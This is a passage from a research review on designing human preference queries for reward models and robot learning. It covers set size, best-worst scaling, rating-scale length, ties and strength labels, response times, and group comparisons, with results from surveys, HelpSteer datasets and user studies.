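The consistency curve peaks at an entropy of about 1.0 (95% confidence band 0.8 to 1.2). People answered less consistently when questions were much easier or much harder. The table applies the curve to some invented sets.

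| Options | Entropy | β as a share of its peak |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally good | 0.69 | 99% |
| Three equally good | 1.10 | 100% |
| Four equally good | 1.39 | 97% |
| Six equally good | 1.79 | 90% |
| Six, with one chosen 95% of the time | 0.28 | 93% |

The predicted declines in β are small, about 1% when going from two equally good options to four and about 9% when going from two to six. By the earlier break-even figures, ranking four drafts could easily remain worthwhile after declines of this size, but picking one draft from four only breaks even if β falls by 3%.

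However, the set size never changed within a survey, and each survey had its own attribute weights, so the curve comes mainly from differences in how similar the options were. Using it to predict the effect of adding options is therefore an extrapolation. The common curve may also hide larger effects. The separate estimates for moose hunting imply that β fell by about 36% between its peak and a set of three equally good sites, though those estimates are very imprecise.

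Swait and Adamowicz suggest that people try harder as questions become more difficult, until the effort is too much for them. Occasional random answers could also explain why β looks low for easy questions. Suppose people answer at random 10% of the time and otherwise follow a logit model with β = 1. In an easy pair, the random answers reduce how often people choose the better option from 99% to 94%, and the estimated β drops to 0.60. In a close pair, they reduce it only from 60% to 59%, and the estimated β drops to 0.90. Removing the easy questions would then raise the estimated β without making people any more careful.

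The effect of earlier questions also differed between surveys. In the caribou survey, β peaked after one or two questions and then fell, which suggests fatigue. In the orange juice survey, β rose over 16 questions, which suggests that people were learning.

Swait and Adamowicz also studied real trips by hunters who chose among up to 13 sites they knew. In these data, β kept rising with entropy. Hunters who knew more sites were probably more experienced, so this is the same kind of selection that Burton and Rigby found.

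Entropy describes the options, and people may not find a high-entropy question hard. *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks* points out that researchers have usually assumed such measures reflect difficulty, and describes a survey that asked people to rate the difficulty of each choice. A developer could collect these ratings for a sample of queries and calculate entropy for the rest from an existing reward model's scores.

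### Strategic answers

People who fully understand the question may also produce a lower β in larger sets. Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, analysed how a rational person would answer a survey that, like a vote, might influence a government's decision.

When a question has two options, choosing the one they like less can only make the worse outcome more likely, so respondents do best to answer truthfully, whatever other people say. Economists call such a question incentive compatible. Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, explain that incentive compatibility also requires that people have to pay if the plan goes ahead, that the offer is take-it-or-leave-it, and that the answer doesn't influence other decisions.

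A third option usually removes this guarantee if only one option can go ahead. Suppose someone likes Plan B best, the current marshes second and Plan A least. They expect few others to support Plan B because it costs $200. Choosing Plan B would then waste their vote, while choosing the current marshes could help stop Plan A. An economist who assumed the answer was truthful would wrongly conclude that this person prefers the current marshes to Plan B.

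Carson and Groves describe two cases in which picking a favourite is still the best strategy. The first is when people have no idea what others will choose, and the most popular option is the most likely to go ahead. The second is when all the options except one will go ahead. For example, if an agency has to close one of four fishing lakes, naming a favourite helps to protect it.

Strategic answers are easy to confuse with noise. People who answer strategically usually choose their second favourite, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. A logit model can fit these choices only with more random error, which lowers the estimate of β. But the errors are systematic. For example, people may pretend to care more about price than they do, and collecting more answers won't remove that bias.

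Strategy can't explain every mistake. Carson and Groves describe a laboratory experiment by Collins and Vossler with three options, in which people had no reason to think that one was more likely to win than another. The overall results were consistent with people answering honestly but making some mistakes, and more complicated rules for deciding the outcome generally led to more mistakes.

Paid labellers have little reason to answer strategically if they gain nothing from the result. Strategic answers would be a more serious problem if a developer let users vote on how a shared chatbot should behave. A user training a personal assistant has no other voters whose choices they need to predict, so a third option wouldn't give them a reason to answer strategically.

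### Best-worst scaling

Researchers can also learn more from the same set by asking for both the best and the worst option, a method called best-worst scaling. If a labeller says that B is the best of four drafts and C is the worst, researchers know the order of five of the six pairs, all except A and D. In general, the two picks give the order of 2K − 3 pairs among K options, which is all three pairs for three options but only 15 of 36 for nine.

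If β is the same for both picks and the four drafts are nearly equal, a best-worst answer carries about as much Fisher information as 2.8 pairwise comparisons, compared with 1.5 for picking only the best. Asking for the worst draft as well therefore nearly doubles the information without adding any text to read.

Louviere and colleagues recommend repeatedly asking people for the best and worst options until they have ranked the whole set. They argue that this is easy for people and less demanding than an ordinary ranking task, but warn that the two methods may produce different orders.

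*Two for the price of one* (2022) tested the claim about effort directly by randomly assigning people to pick the best and worst options, pick the best and second best, or rank the options. All three methods were more efficient than using first choices alone, but people reported the least difficulty with ranking. In the best-worst group, first picks were consistent, but picks of the worst option performed more poorly than the second choices in the other two groups. These results therefore favour ranking or picking the best two.

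In the same experiment, first and second choices implied different preferences, even after allowing for different values of β. People may look for strengths when they pick the best option and for flaws when they pick the worst. The difference is a problem for any reward model that treats all the comparisons from one query as evidence of the same preferences, and a separate β for each pick would not solve it.

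Researchers often recommend best-worst scaling, in which people pick the best and worst items from a set, as an alternative to rating each item separately. *Stated Preference Research in Otolaryngology*, a review of patient surveys, describes it as better than standard rating scales at distinguishing between items and producing consistent answers. One reason is that people use rating scales differently. A generous rater may give every item an 8 or a 9, but still has to choose a best and a worst when asked.

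This is a convincing argument that best-worst questions distinguish better between items, but it doesn't establish that the answers are more reliable. If a labeller thinks four drafts are equally good, a best-worst question forces them to invent a difference, and they may invent another one the next day. A fair test would give the same people the same drafts twice in each format and compare how often the order changed. Ratings can also record that all four drafts are bad, which best-worst scaling can't do because, as *Placing the values and preferences of people most affected by TB* notes, it doesn't measure absolute importance.

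## Studies of rating scales, ties and degrees of preference

A designer can also offer more response options without adding items to compare. A labeller who has read two drafts might choose only between "A" and "B", or among eight degrees of preference. The amount of reading is the same, so an extra response option should take much less effort than an extra draft. It adds useful information only if people can make such fine distinctions and use the options consistently.

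### Scales from two points to 101

Most of the evidence comes from surveys in which people rate one thing at a time. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly students at the University of Leicester, to rate a shop or restaurant they had recently visited. Each person rated the same five aspects of the service, such as promptness, on ten scales with 2 to 11 points, and also by writing down a number from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them completed the questionnaire again.

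In the table, reliability is the correlation between the two occasions, and validity is the correlation with an overall rating of the shop or restaurant. The last three columns show how people rated the scales themselves, out of 100.

| Points | Reliability | Validity | Easy to use | Quick to use | Lets me express my feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 79 | 87 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 81 | 87 | 40 |
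| 4 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 82 | 86 | 52 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 84 | 85 | 64 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 81 | 85 | 63 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 82 | 84 | 69 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 82 | 83 | 69 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 81 | 82 | 73 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 83 | 83 | 76 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 77 | 78 | 73 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 74 | 71 | 79 |

Reliability rose with the number of scale points up to eight or nine, then fell slightly. The two- and three-point scales were significantly less reliable than the six- to ten-point scales, and the 101-point scale was significantly less reliable than the eight- and nine-point scales. Validity also tended to be lower for the shortest scales, but none of those differences was significant.

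People found all the scales with up to ten points about equally easy to use. Their main complaint about short scales was that these didn't let them express what they felt. Preston and Colman asked how quick each scale was to use but did not time anyone, so the small decline in that column reflects people's impressions of speed. People answered the same five questions 11 times in one questionnaire, so they may have remembered an earlier answer and converted it to the next scale, which would make the scales look more alike than they are.

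Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories*, similarly recommend at least four categories and found little gain from seven onwards. Preston and Colman, however, cite one earlier study that found two categories were enough and another that recommended more than 20.

### Why the gains level off

A simple calculation explains most of this pattern. Suppose people's opinions are spread evenly over a range, and each person picks the nearest of K evenly spaced points. Rounding then loses a share of the variation in opinions equal to

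$$\frac{1}{K^2}$$

The share of variation lost is 25% with two points, 11% with three, 4% with five, 2% with seven and 1% with ten. Going from seven points to ten recovers about one percentage point. This is small compared with the noise in people's answers, since a reliability of 0.93 means that about 7% of the variation is not stable from one occasion to the next.

Reliability might fall on very long scales, which the calculation does not explain. Lozano and colleagues warn that people introduce new errors when a scale has more categories than they can tell apart. For example, someone who can't distinguish 71 from 74 has to pick one arbitrarily.

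People may also simplify a long scale for themselves. Barrington-Leigh (2017), in *A critique of the econometrics of happiness*, looked at Canadians who had rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. The most common answer was 8, but answers also peaked at 0, 5 and 10. These additional peaks were larger among people with less education, and Barrington-Leigh argues that people less comfortable with numbers use fewer of the options. Similarly, in an online survey with a slider that moved in steps of 0.1, many people placed it exactly on a whole or half number, although this took extra care.

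This habit distorts results as well as adding noise. Someone who uses only 0, 5 and 10 might report a satisfaction of 7 as 5 and a satisfaction of 8 as 10, so a small real difference becomes a large recorded one. When Barrington-Leigh modelled the habit, the estimated effects of education and income on life satisfaction increased. AI developers who treat "much better" as three times "slightly better" risk the same distortion if some labellers use only the extremes.

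Barrington-Leigh cites several studies that favour 11-point numerical scales over seven-point and nearly continuous ones. The best number of points probably depends on who is answering and how precise their opinions are, but there is little support for using far more than ten.

### Labels and midpoints

Worded options impose a different kind of load from numbered ones. Barrington-Leigh cites a recommendation to offer at most four or five worded options in spoken interviews, where people have to remember them. Written surveys can offer more, but scales with more than five or seven points usually have labels only at the two ends. Preston and Colman also labelled only the ends, so their results don't show whether labelling every point would help.

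They also did not set out to test midpoints, but only their scales with an odd number of points had one. Reliability rose smoothly from four points to eight, with no visible advantage for odd or even scales. The three-point scale did slightly worse than the two-point scale on both reliability and validity, though the differences were not significant. These results give no reason to expect that adding a neutral reply to a two-way choice will make answers more reliable.

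### Reply scales for comparing AI answers

Developers have made different choices about ties. Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models, lets people declare a tie. The eight-point scale, which Lambert traces to Anthropic's 2022 work on its Claude models, has no midpoint, so labellers have to favour one answer. Anthropic trained its reward model only on which answer labellers preferred, not on how strongly they preferred it. If labellers had used all eight replies equally often, each reply would have carried three bits of information, and training would have used only one.

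The chip company NVIDIA uses six preference options in its public HelpSteer datasets, with three strengths in each direction. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) let annotators call either answer "slightly better", "better" or "much better". A seventh option, "neither response is valid", was for pairs so bad that choosing a winner was pointless. They left out a tie option to encourage annotators to look harder for small differences instead of avoiding a choice.

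Wang, Bukharin and colleagues made every annotator choose between the two answers, but ties still appeared when they combined the votes. For each pair, they averaged the three most similar votes and rounded the result to a whole number. If two annotators slightly preferred the first answer and one slightly preferred the second, the average rounded to zero. The average rounded to zero for 22% of the pairs, and they left these pairs out of training.

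Still, comparing answers directly revealed differences that rating them separately did not. The same annotators had rated each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale. When two answers had equal ratings, annotators consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

### A model of "about equal"

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, describe a robot that asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Few people could tell the difference, so a forced answer would be close to a coin toss. They therefore extended the logit choice model with an "about equal" reply. If d is the value of option 1 minus the value of option 2, and β = 1, then

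$$P(1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta-d}}, \qquad P(2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta+d}}$$

$$P(\text{about equal}) = \left(e^{2\delta}-1\right)P(1)\,P(2)$$

The new parameter δ is the minimum perceivable difference. The model is equivalent to assuming that a person perceives the difference d with some random error and answers "about equal" if the perceived difference is smaller than δ. With δ = 0, nobody gives that answer and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

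Suppose labellers compare 1,000 pairs of drafts that differ in value by 0.1 and another 1,000 that differ by 3. The table shows the expected replies for δ = 1, with a forced choice and with an "about equal" option.

| | Close pairs | Clear pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice: picked the better draft | 525 | 953 |
| Forced choice: picked the worse draft | 475 | 47 |
| With the option: picked the better draft | 289 | 881 |
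| With the option: "about equal" | 461 | 101 |
| With the option: picked the worse draft | 250 | 18 |

Labellers make 522 mistakes when forced to choose, compared with 268 when they can say "about equal". But the 475 forced-choice mistakes on close pairs aren't necessarily harmful. The logit model predicts a split of 525 to 475 for drafts this close, so a reward model trained on enough of these answers should learn that the drafts are almost equally good.

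The real danger is that something irrelevant will decide the close cases. Suppose the worse draft in every close pair is also the longer one, and everyone who would have said "about equal" picks the longer draft. The worse drafts then win 711 to 289. A reward model trained on these choices would score them 0.9 higher than the better drafts, although they should score 0.1 lower, and more data would only reduce the uncertainty around that wrong estimate.

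The HelpSteer2 data weakly suggest that an answer's position mainly influences close decisions. Annotators slightly preferred the second answer in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%, while stronger preferences were almost balanced, at 23.1% and 21.7%. However, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues note that stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

Bıyık and colleagues found that with the "about equal" option, simulated users gave fewer wrong answers and the robot learned faster. But the simulated users followed the formula above, so the result shows only that the option helps people who behave like the model. They used forced choices when they tested their system with real people.

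### How much information strength can add

The same model gives an upper limit on what finer replies can contribute. Suppose labellers perceive the difference between two drafts with random error and report its size honestly, and that the learning system knows where each category begins and ends. If the drafts are equally good and all K replies are equally likely, one reply contains as much Fisher information as

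$$\frac{4}{3}\left(1-\frac{1}{K^2}\right)$$

forced choices. Three replies are worth 1.19 forced choices, six are worth 1.30 and eight are worth 1.31. Even an infinitely fine scale is worth only 1.33. The gains level off for the same reason as with ratings, and the term 1/K² is the same too.

Reporting the strength of a preference adds much more information when one draft is clearly better. Labellers would pick the better draft 95% of the time if it were ahead by three units and 99% of the time if it were ahead by five, so forced choices barely distinguish the two cases. For a three-unit difference, one perfectly fine-grained report of strength gives about as much information as seven forced choices.

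Labellers can say how strongly they prefer a response without reading anything extra, which is a good argument for asking them. But the argument depends on labellers meaning the same thing by "much better" and the training method using the information correctly.

### Do strength labels improve the trained model?

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tested two ways of using the strength m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The first requires a larger gap between the scores of the chosen answer, r_c, and the rejected answer, r_r, when the preference is strong. The second gives strong preferences more weight in training:

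$$\text{margin loss} = -\log\sigma(r_c-r_r-m), \qquad \text{weighted loss} = -m\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)$$

They measured the results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that test whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score.

| Use of strength | Trained on comparisons only | Trained on helpfulness ratings first |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
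| Weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Weighting the loss by preference strength improved the score by about one point in both cases, while using strength as a margin made little difference. Because the weighted loss counts a slight preference only a third as much as a strong one, some of the gain may come from giving unreliable answers less weight rather than from learning how much better the preferred responses are.

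RewardBench is also a doubtful measure of such a small gain. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) later criticised it in *HelpSteer3-Preference* because irrelevant clues, such as the formatting of mathematical answers, could give away the correct choice.

The benefit was even less clear in the language models themselves. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. On Arena Hard, a test with difficult prompts, the model scored 52.8 when training did not use preference strength, 52.6 with the margin and 52.9 with the weight. These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty in each score, which was nearly three points.

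Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, repeated the comparison with the larger HelpSteer3 dataset. They trained two sizes of Meta's Llama model with and without a fixed margin for strength of preference, then used an existing reward model to compare the answers. The one-billion-parameter model with the margin won 51% of comparisons on 800 prompts, which is no real difference. The eight-billion-parameter model with the margin won 55% (95% confidence interval 51% to 58%).

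A method called SimPO, which ignores strength of preference but adjusts for answer length, did better at the larger size and won 59% against ordinary DPO. The best method combined strength margins with length adjustment and a separate noise level for each prompt, and won 65%. Strength labels can therefore help, but correcting for length seems to matter at least as much. These results also come from one training run per method, with no human judges.

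Both groups excluded pairs with an overall preference of zero, so their experiments don't show whether training on pairs rated about equal would improve a reward model. Christiano and colleagues trained on ties but did not isolate the effect.

### Do people agree about strength?

Before filtering, the HelpSteer2 annotators had a weighted kappa of 0.489, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues describe as moderate. Weighted kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept the three most similar votes for each pair and removed pairs where those votes still differed by more than two points. Removing the pairs that averaged zero raised it to 0.878. Some increase was inevitable because the filtering removed disagreements, so the first figure is a better guide to how consistently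 people use the scale.

Khorasani and colleagues' test of whether strong preferences are more reliable has the same problem. They hid one annotator's vote on each pair in HelpSteer3 and, where the other annotators agreed on the better answer, checked whether the hidden vote favoured it too. It did 96% of the time when the others had a weak preference and 100% when they had a moderate or strong one.

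However, the dataset's filter guarantees the 100% figure. Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept three votes per pair and removed pairs with votes more than two points apart. Because the scale has no zero, opposite votes are always at least two points apart, so a pair with opposite votes stays in the dataset only if every vote is "slightly better". If two annotators had said "much better" and the third had preferred the other answer, the pair would have been removed. Strong preferences are plausibly more reliable, but a convincing test needs the unfiltered votes.

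HelpSteer3 also suggests that different groups use the scale differently. It has the same response options as HelpSteer2, but two companies supplied the annotators. Annotators from Scale AI, who judged general, scientific and coding answers, most often chose "better" in one direction or the other. Annotators from Translated, who judged answers in languages other than English, gave preferences that clustered around zero.

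Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced more similar answers. The first explanation is doubtful because Scale AI also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2, where preferences clustered around zero too. The second fits better, since the prompts for both HelpSteer2 and the multilingual set came from ShareGPT, a collection of older ChatGPT conversations. But if the companies do train people differently, a weighted loss would give one company's annotators more influence for no good reason.

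### Sliders and the cost of precision

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) compared a fine scale with a coarse one. People watched pairs of videos of a robot serving a drink and taught it which behaviour they preferred. In one format they chose the first video, the second or "about equal". In the other they moved a slider with 21 positions between the two videos. Eighteen people took part in one experiment and 14 in another, and each answered ten queries per condition.

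The robot predicted people's answers to ten new queries significantly better after learning from the slider than from the three-way choice. The main test collected those answers with the slider, which may have favoured it. People rated the three-way choice slightly but significantly easier, and did not find the slider significantly more expressive. They were about equally satisfied with the behaviour the robot learned from each.

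The slider was probably finer than necessary. Wilde and colleagues estimated from pilot trials that people's placements had a typical error of 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is three or four slider positions. A scale with six or seven options might have captured most of the same information. Response times may also give some information about the strength of a preference without adding response options.

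The evidence therefore favours a few degrees of preference over either a simple choice between two answers or a very fine scale, though the measured benefits for language models are small. A developer can merge "slightly better" and "much better", as Anthropic did, but can't recover the strength of a preference from a plain "A". A labeller who chooses a tie doesn't reveal which answer they lean towards. "Slightly better" records both the direction and the doubt, so a developer can give that judgement less weight without discarding it.

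## Simulations and user studies in which people teach robots and simulated agents

A finer reply scale gets more information from the same two options. Robotics researchers have focused more on which options to show, because a person teaching a robot may answer only 10 or 20 questions. Their software chooses each new question based on the earlier answers.

### Choosing between reward functions

Mindermann and colleagues start with an example of a mistake that is easy to make when writing a reward function by hand. Alice is programming an assistant to buy flights. She tells it to minimise the price, sees it pick a $6 flight with a layover, and adds a penalty for layovers. It then picks a $7 nonstop flight, which is what she wants, so she stops adjusting the reward function. But she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, and the assistant later buys one.

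An earlier method, inverse reward design, treats Alice's reward function only as evidence that the behaviour it produced in her tests was good. From this, the system can infer that the $7 flight was the best one available, but not whether she would take a cheap overnight flight over an expensive daytime one.

Mindermann and colleagues show a person, Alice, a set of K reward functions, and she chooses the one whose behaviour she likes best. For example, the system can leave out every reward function that would make the agent buy a $7 flight, and ask Alice to choose between one that leads it to buy a $6 overnight flight and one that leads it to buy an $8 daytime flight. If she picks the daytime flight, the system learns that overnight flights need a larger penalty.

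To choose the set, the system calculates how much it expects to learn from the answer:

$$\text{information gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid r)\big]$$

H is entropy and r is the person's true reward function. The first term measures how uncertain the system's prediction of Alice's pick is. The second measures how uncertain that prediction would still be if r were known exactly. A good query has an answer that the system can't predict but Alice can give with confidence. The earlier formula for the information in a pick with errors is a special case in which every option is equally likely to be the best.

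With 100 candidate reward functions, there are about 75 million possible sets of five, and checking them all would take too long. Mindermann and colleagues instead build the set greedily. They start with one random candidate and keep adding whichever candidate raises the information gain most until the set is full. This takes fewer than 500 calculations, and the resulting queries worked as well as the best of 10,000 random sets.

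### Large sets first, small sets later

Mindermann and colleagues then tested randomly chosen sets of reward functions, of different sizes, on simulated people. After each answer, they measured how much value the system lost in new situations because it didn't know the true reward function. The largest set contained all 10,000 possible reward functions, so choosing from it was the same as ordinary inverse reward design.

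Larger sets did better on the first query, but after as few as five queries, a small set gave better results in new situations than choosing from all 10,000 reward functions. A person who sees the full set keeps picking reward functions that lead to the best behaviour, so later answers mostly repeat the first. Small sets often leave out the best behaviour, so the person has to compare second-best ones. If people never made mistakes, pairwise comparisons could eventually rank all 10,000 reward functions, while choosing from the full set would only ever identify the top one.

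This is a good argument for varying which options people see, but it provides no evidence that small queries are easier to answer, because the simulated person had a β of 0.5 at every set size and the system was given that value. Mindermann and colleagues suggest that people are more accurate with small sets, but left user studies to future work.

Larger sets were sometimes better. When the system chose the options itself, they substantially reduced the total loss over the whole series of queries. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that they "unrealistically assumed" that answers stay equally good as sets grow. They suggest that a system could begin with a large set and move to smaller ones. This order would suit the simulated person, but it would give real people the hardest question first, when they have had the least practice.

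### Sliders instead of longer lists

Choosing between two reward functions can be hard if they differ in many ways. An assistant using one might buy cheaper flights with better departure times but more layovers and less legroom. Mindermann and colleagues designed feature queries to avoid this problem. The system fixes most of the reward function's weights and asks the user to set only a few, for example by moving a slider for overnight flights and watching how the assistant's choice changes.

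A single slider with nine positions covers nine reward functions, and three sliders with three positions each cover 27. The user doesn't have to read a list of 27 options and can concentrate on what one or two features do. In the simulations, even queries with a single slider were effective, especially when the system chose both which feature the slider controlled and the fixed values of the others.

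The simulated person again had the same β whether the sliders covered nine reward functions or 27. A real person may stop at the first position that looks acceptable, as Caplin and colleagues' students did with sums. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) tested a related idea with people. Each person answered 20 ordinary comparisons and 20 with extra questions about features, then compared the behaviours the system had learned from each set. Mindermann and colleagues cite this work as showing that asking about features can make learning more efficient.

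### Questions that people can answer

Bıyık and colleagues used the same information-gain rule to avoid questions with nearly tied options, such as their example of two almost identical robot speeds. The table shows why this works, assuming that there are as many types of user as options, that all types are equally common, and that each type has one favourite and likes the other options equally. Both set sizes use the same β.

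| How distinct the options are | Information gain, pair | Information gain, set of four |
|---|---|---|
| People pick their favourite from a pair 60% of the time | 0.03 bits | 0.03 bits |
| People pick their favourite from a pair 95% of the time | 0.71 bits | 1.21 bits |

Going from two options to four adds half a bit of information when the options are distinct and none when they are nearly the same. Making the options more distinct adds more than half a bit, whether there are two options or four. A system that shows four similar videos would therefore learn much less than one that shows two different videos, even if the person paid full attention to all four.

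Many robots at the time used a different rule, volume removal, which selects questions that eliminate as many candidate reward functions as possible. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a set of K identical options gets the highest possible score under this rule, 1 − 1/K, although the person's answer provides no information. The score is 0.5 for two copies and 0.89 for nine, so a system that could also choose K would tend towards large sets of identical options. Volume removal works in practice only because the search usually settles on another question before it finds a set of identical options.

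Bıyık and colleagues tested the two rules on 15 people who taught a simulated car and a simulated robot that tossed objects into baskets, and 12 people who taught a real robot arm. In each task, people answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order. They rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three tasks. In both simulated tasks, they also said significantly less often that they couldn't tell the two options apart when answering information-gain questions, and they preferred the behaviour the system learned from those questions.

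Every question in the study had two options, so the large differences in reported ease came from which options people saw. As in the surveys, the similarity of the options can matter as much as their number.

However, the rule doesn't account for the effort of comparing the options, which could be considerable for two long videos or nine drafts. It calculates difficulty from the choice model, so a question counts as easy whenever one option is worth much more to the person. Bıyık and colleagues allow for this effort by subtracting a penalty from each question's information gain and stopping when no remaining question's gain exceeds its penalty. They mention answering time as one possible basis for the penalty. A designer could use the same formula to choose K by adding a penalty for each extra option, but would need to measure how answering time and errors grow with the number of options.

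### Telling people what to look at

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) measured workload with the NASA-TLX questionnaire. Twelve people taught a simulated robot arm to carry a mug of coffee upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and a person. They all compared two movements at a time, answering ten questions for each of two tasks.

The study varied whether the system began with a better estimate of which features it still had to learn about, which made its questions more relevant, and whether it told people which feature it was unsure about and asked them to focus on it. Each of these was done in half of the conditions.

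Naming the feature and asking more relevant questions both significantly improved what the robot learned. Naming the feature also reduced workload and made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002 for both), while asking more relevant questions had no detectable effect on workload (p = 0.99). That null result is consistent with the results on easy questions, because every condition used the information-gain rule and should already have avoided pairs that looked the same.

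The number of features people must weigh can affect cognitive load even when there are only two options. Comparing four drafts for accuracy alone may be less tiring than comparing two for accuracy, tone, length and clarity. A developer could easily test this by adding a line of instructions to the query.

But narrowing people's attention has drawbacks. One participant in the study wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without help. In simulations where the robot had only one feature left to learn about, naming it helped at first, but performance later declined because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the rest.

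Merker and colleagues also compared these ratings with those of 12 other people who had taught a robot by moving its arm. Physical demand was much lower for preference queries (3.8 against 31.7). Overall workload was also lower (17.4 against 24.2), but the difference was not significant and nearly disappeared when they left out physical demand. With pairwise queries, people don't have to move a heavy arm, but they may have to think about as much.

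### Comparing whole groups

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) let people judge many behaviours at once. Their interface shows all the recorded videos in a circular chart, with similar ones next to each other. A user selects two groups of videos, removes any that don't belong, and says which group is closer to the desired behaviour. The user still chooses between two options, but each option can contain several videos.

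The software turns each answer into pairs for training. If one group has eight videos and the other five, it could create 40 pairs, but Kompatscher and colleagues create only eight, enough for every video to appear at least once. When they used all the pairs, the trained robot often got stuck in mediocre behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues had a similar problem with pairs from the same ranking but solved it differently.

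Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning used this interface and an ordinary pairwise one to teach a simulated one-legged robot to move to the right. They spent 21 minutes giving feedback with each.

| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences collected | – | 86.7% more |
| Preferences that contradicted the assigned goal | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |

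Together, the first two rows imply about 91% more correct preferences in the same time. But eight preferences from one group comparison, like the pairs from a ranking, contain less information than eight separate answers. The trained robot's reward is a better measure. It was higher with group comparisons in seven of the ten sessions, but Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim statistical significance with so few people.

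The error rate could also be lower because small mistakes about individual videos partly cancel out when someone judges a group as a whole, even if they judge no more carefully. Users could also choose groups that were clearly different. However, a group that is better on average can contain a video that is worse than some in the other group, so a correct answer about the groups can still produce a wrongly ranked pair of videos.

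People found the group interface more efficient and useful, but harder to use. One of the most successful participants said that it allowed more comparisons at once but was "more cognitively demanding", while the pairwise tool was quick. Another preferred the pairwise tool because it had only three options. These findings come from interviews and ratings of ease of use, not a workload questionnaire. The study also can't isolate the effect of group size, because the group interface also let people explore the videos, choose what to compare and see their previous answers.

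In a simulation with six tasks, Kompatscher and colleagues compared pairs chosen by the system, groups chosen by the system, and groups chosen by a simulated user. When the number of preferences was unlimited, both kinds of groups did better on average than pairs, but only the user's groups did significantly better. When the number of preferences was held equal, the normalised rewards were 0.58 for pairs, −0.003 for the system's groups and 0.92 for the user's groups. The system's groups were significantly worse than pairs (p = 0.04), while the advantage of the user's groups over pairs was not significant (p = 0.08).

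Groups produced more preferences, but each preference was less useful unless the user had chosen the groups well. The simulated user was unrealistically good at choosing them because it could use every group's true average reward to find comparisons that ranged evenly from bad behaviour to good, whereas a person has to discover those differences by looking at a chart of videos.

*Promptable Behaviors* (2023) reports a similar benefit for a system that learns how a household robot should balance several goals. In a human evaluation, comparing groups of the robot's movements was 17.8% more effective than comparing pairs. It was also less ambiguous when the groups differed clearly, which again suggests that groups help when they make a difference easier to see.

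### Response times as free information

Answers to easy questions, like forced choices between clearly unequal drafts, reveal little about the strength of the preference. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, infer that strength from how long people take to answer, without adding options or answer categories.

They use a psychological model in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold in favour of one. If u is the difference in value and a is the threshold, then

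$$P(\text{better option}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2au}}, \qquad \text{average decision time} = \frac{a}{u}\tanh(au)$$

Suppose a = 1. People pick the better option 98.2% of the time when the difference in value, u, is 2, and 99.97% of the time when it is 4, but their average decision time falls by almost half, from 0.48 to 0.25 units. If each choice is coded as +1 or −1, dividing the average choice by the average time gives u/a, which is exactly 2 in the first case and 4 in the second.

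Li and colleagues tested the method in simulations based on real food choices by groups of 42, 31 and 39 people. When total answering time was fixed, a system that used response times found the best item more reliably than one that used only choices. A system designed to ask hard questions did worst, partly because those questions took longer to answer, so it could ask fewer. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) developed a method that is less sensitive to errors in the model of response times, and it beat learning from choices alone on image comparisons.

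This works less well when the options are close in value, and Li and colleagues warn that people have to stay focused. It may also be harder to use for text. Someone comparing two snacks can recognise them quickly, but a labeller comparing two long answers probably spends most of the time reading. The software would need to separate reading from deciding, perhaps by showing the answers first and timing only the choice. The model also covers only two options, so larger sets would need a different one.

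### Building a ranking from pairwise questions

A system can also obtain a ranking by showing only two options at a time. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, keep a ranked list of video clips and insert new ones by binary search. The person first compares the new clip with one in the middle of the list. If they prefer the new clip, they compare it with one in the middle of the upper half, and so on until the system finds where it belongs. If they judge two clips equal, the new clip joins the other one's group.

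This gets far more training data from each answer. In simulations with 100 questions per list, the system could place about 47 clips, and each answer produced about 11 training pairs. The table shows how often the simulated robot completed two tasks after 500 answers in total, with only the number of questions per list varied.

| Questions per list | Pressing a button | Pulling a lever |
|---|---|---|
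| 1 (separate pairs) | 37% | 70% |
| 10 | 54% | 70% |
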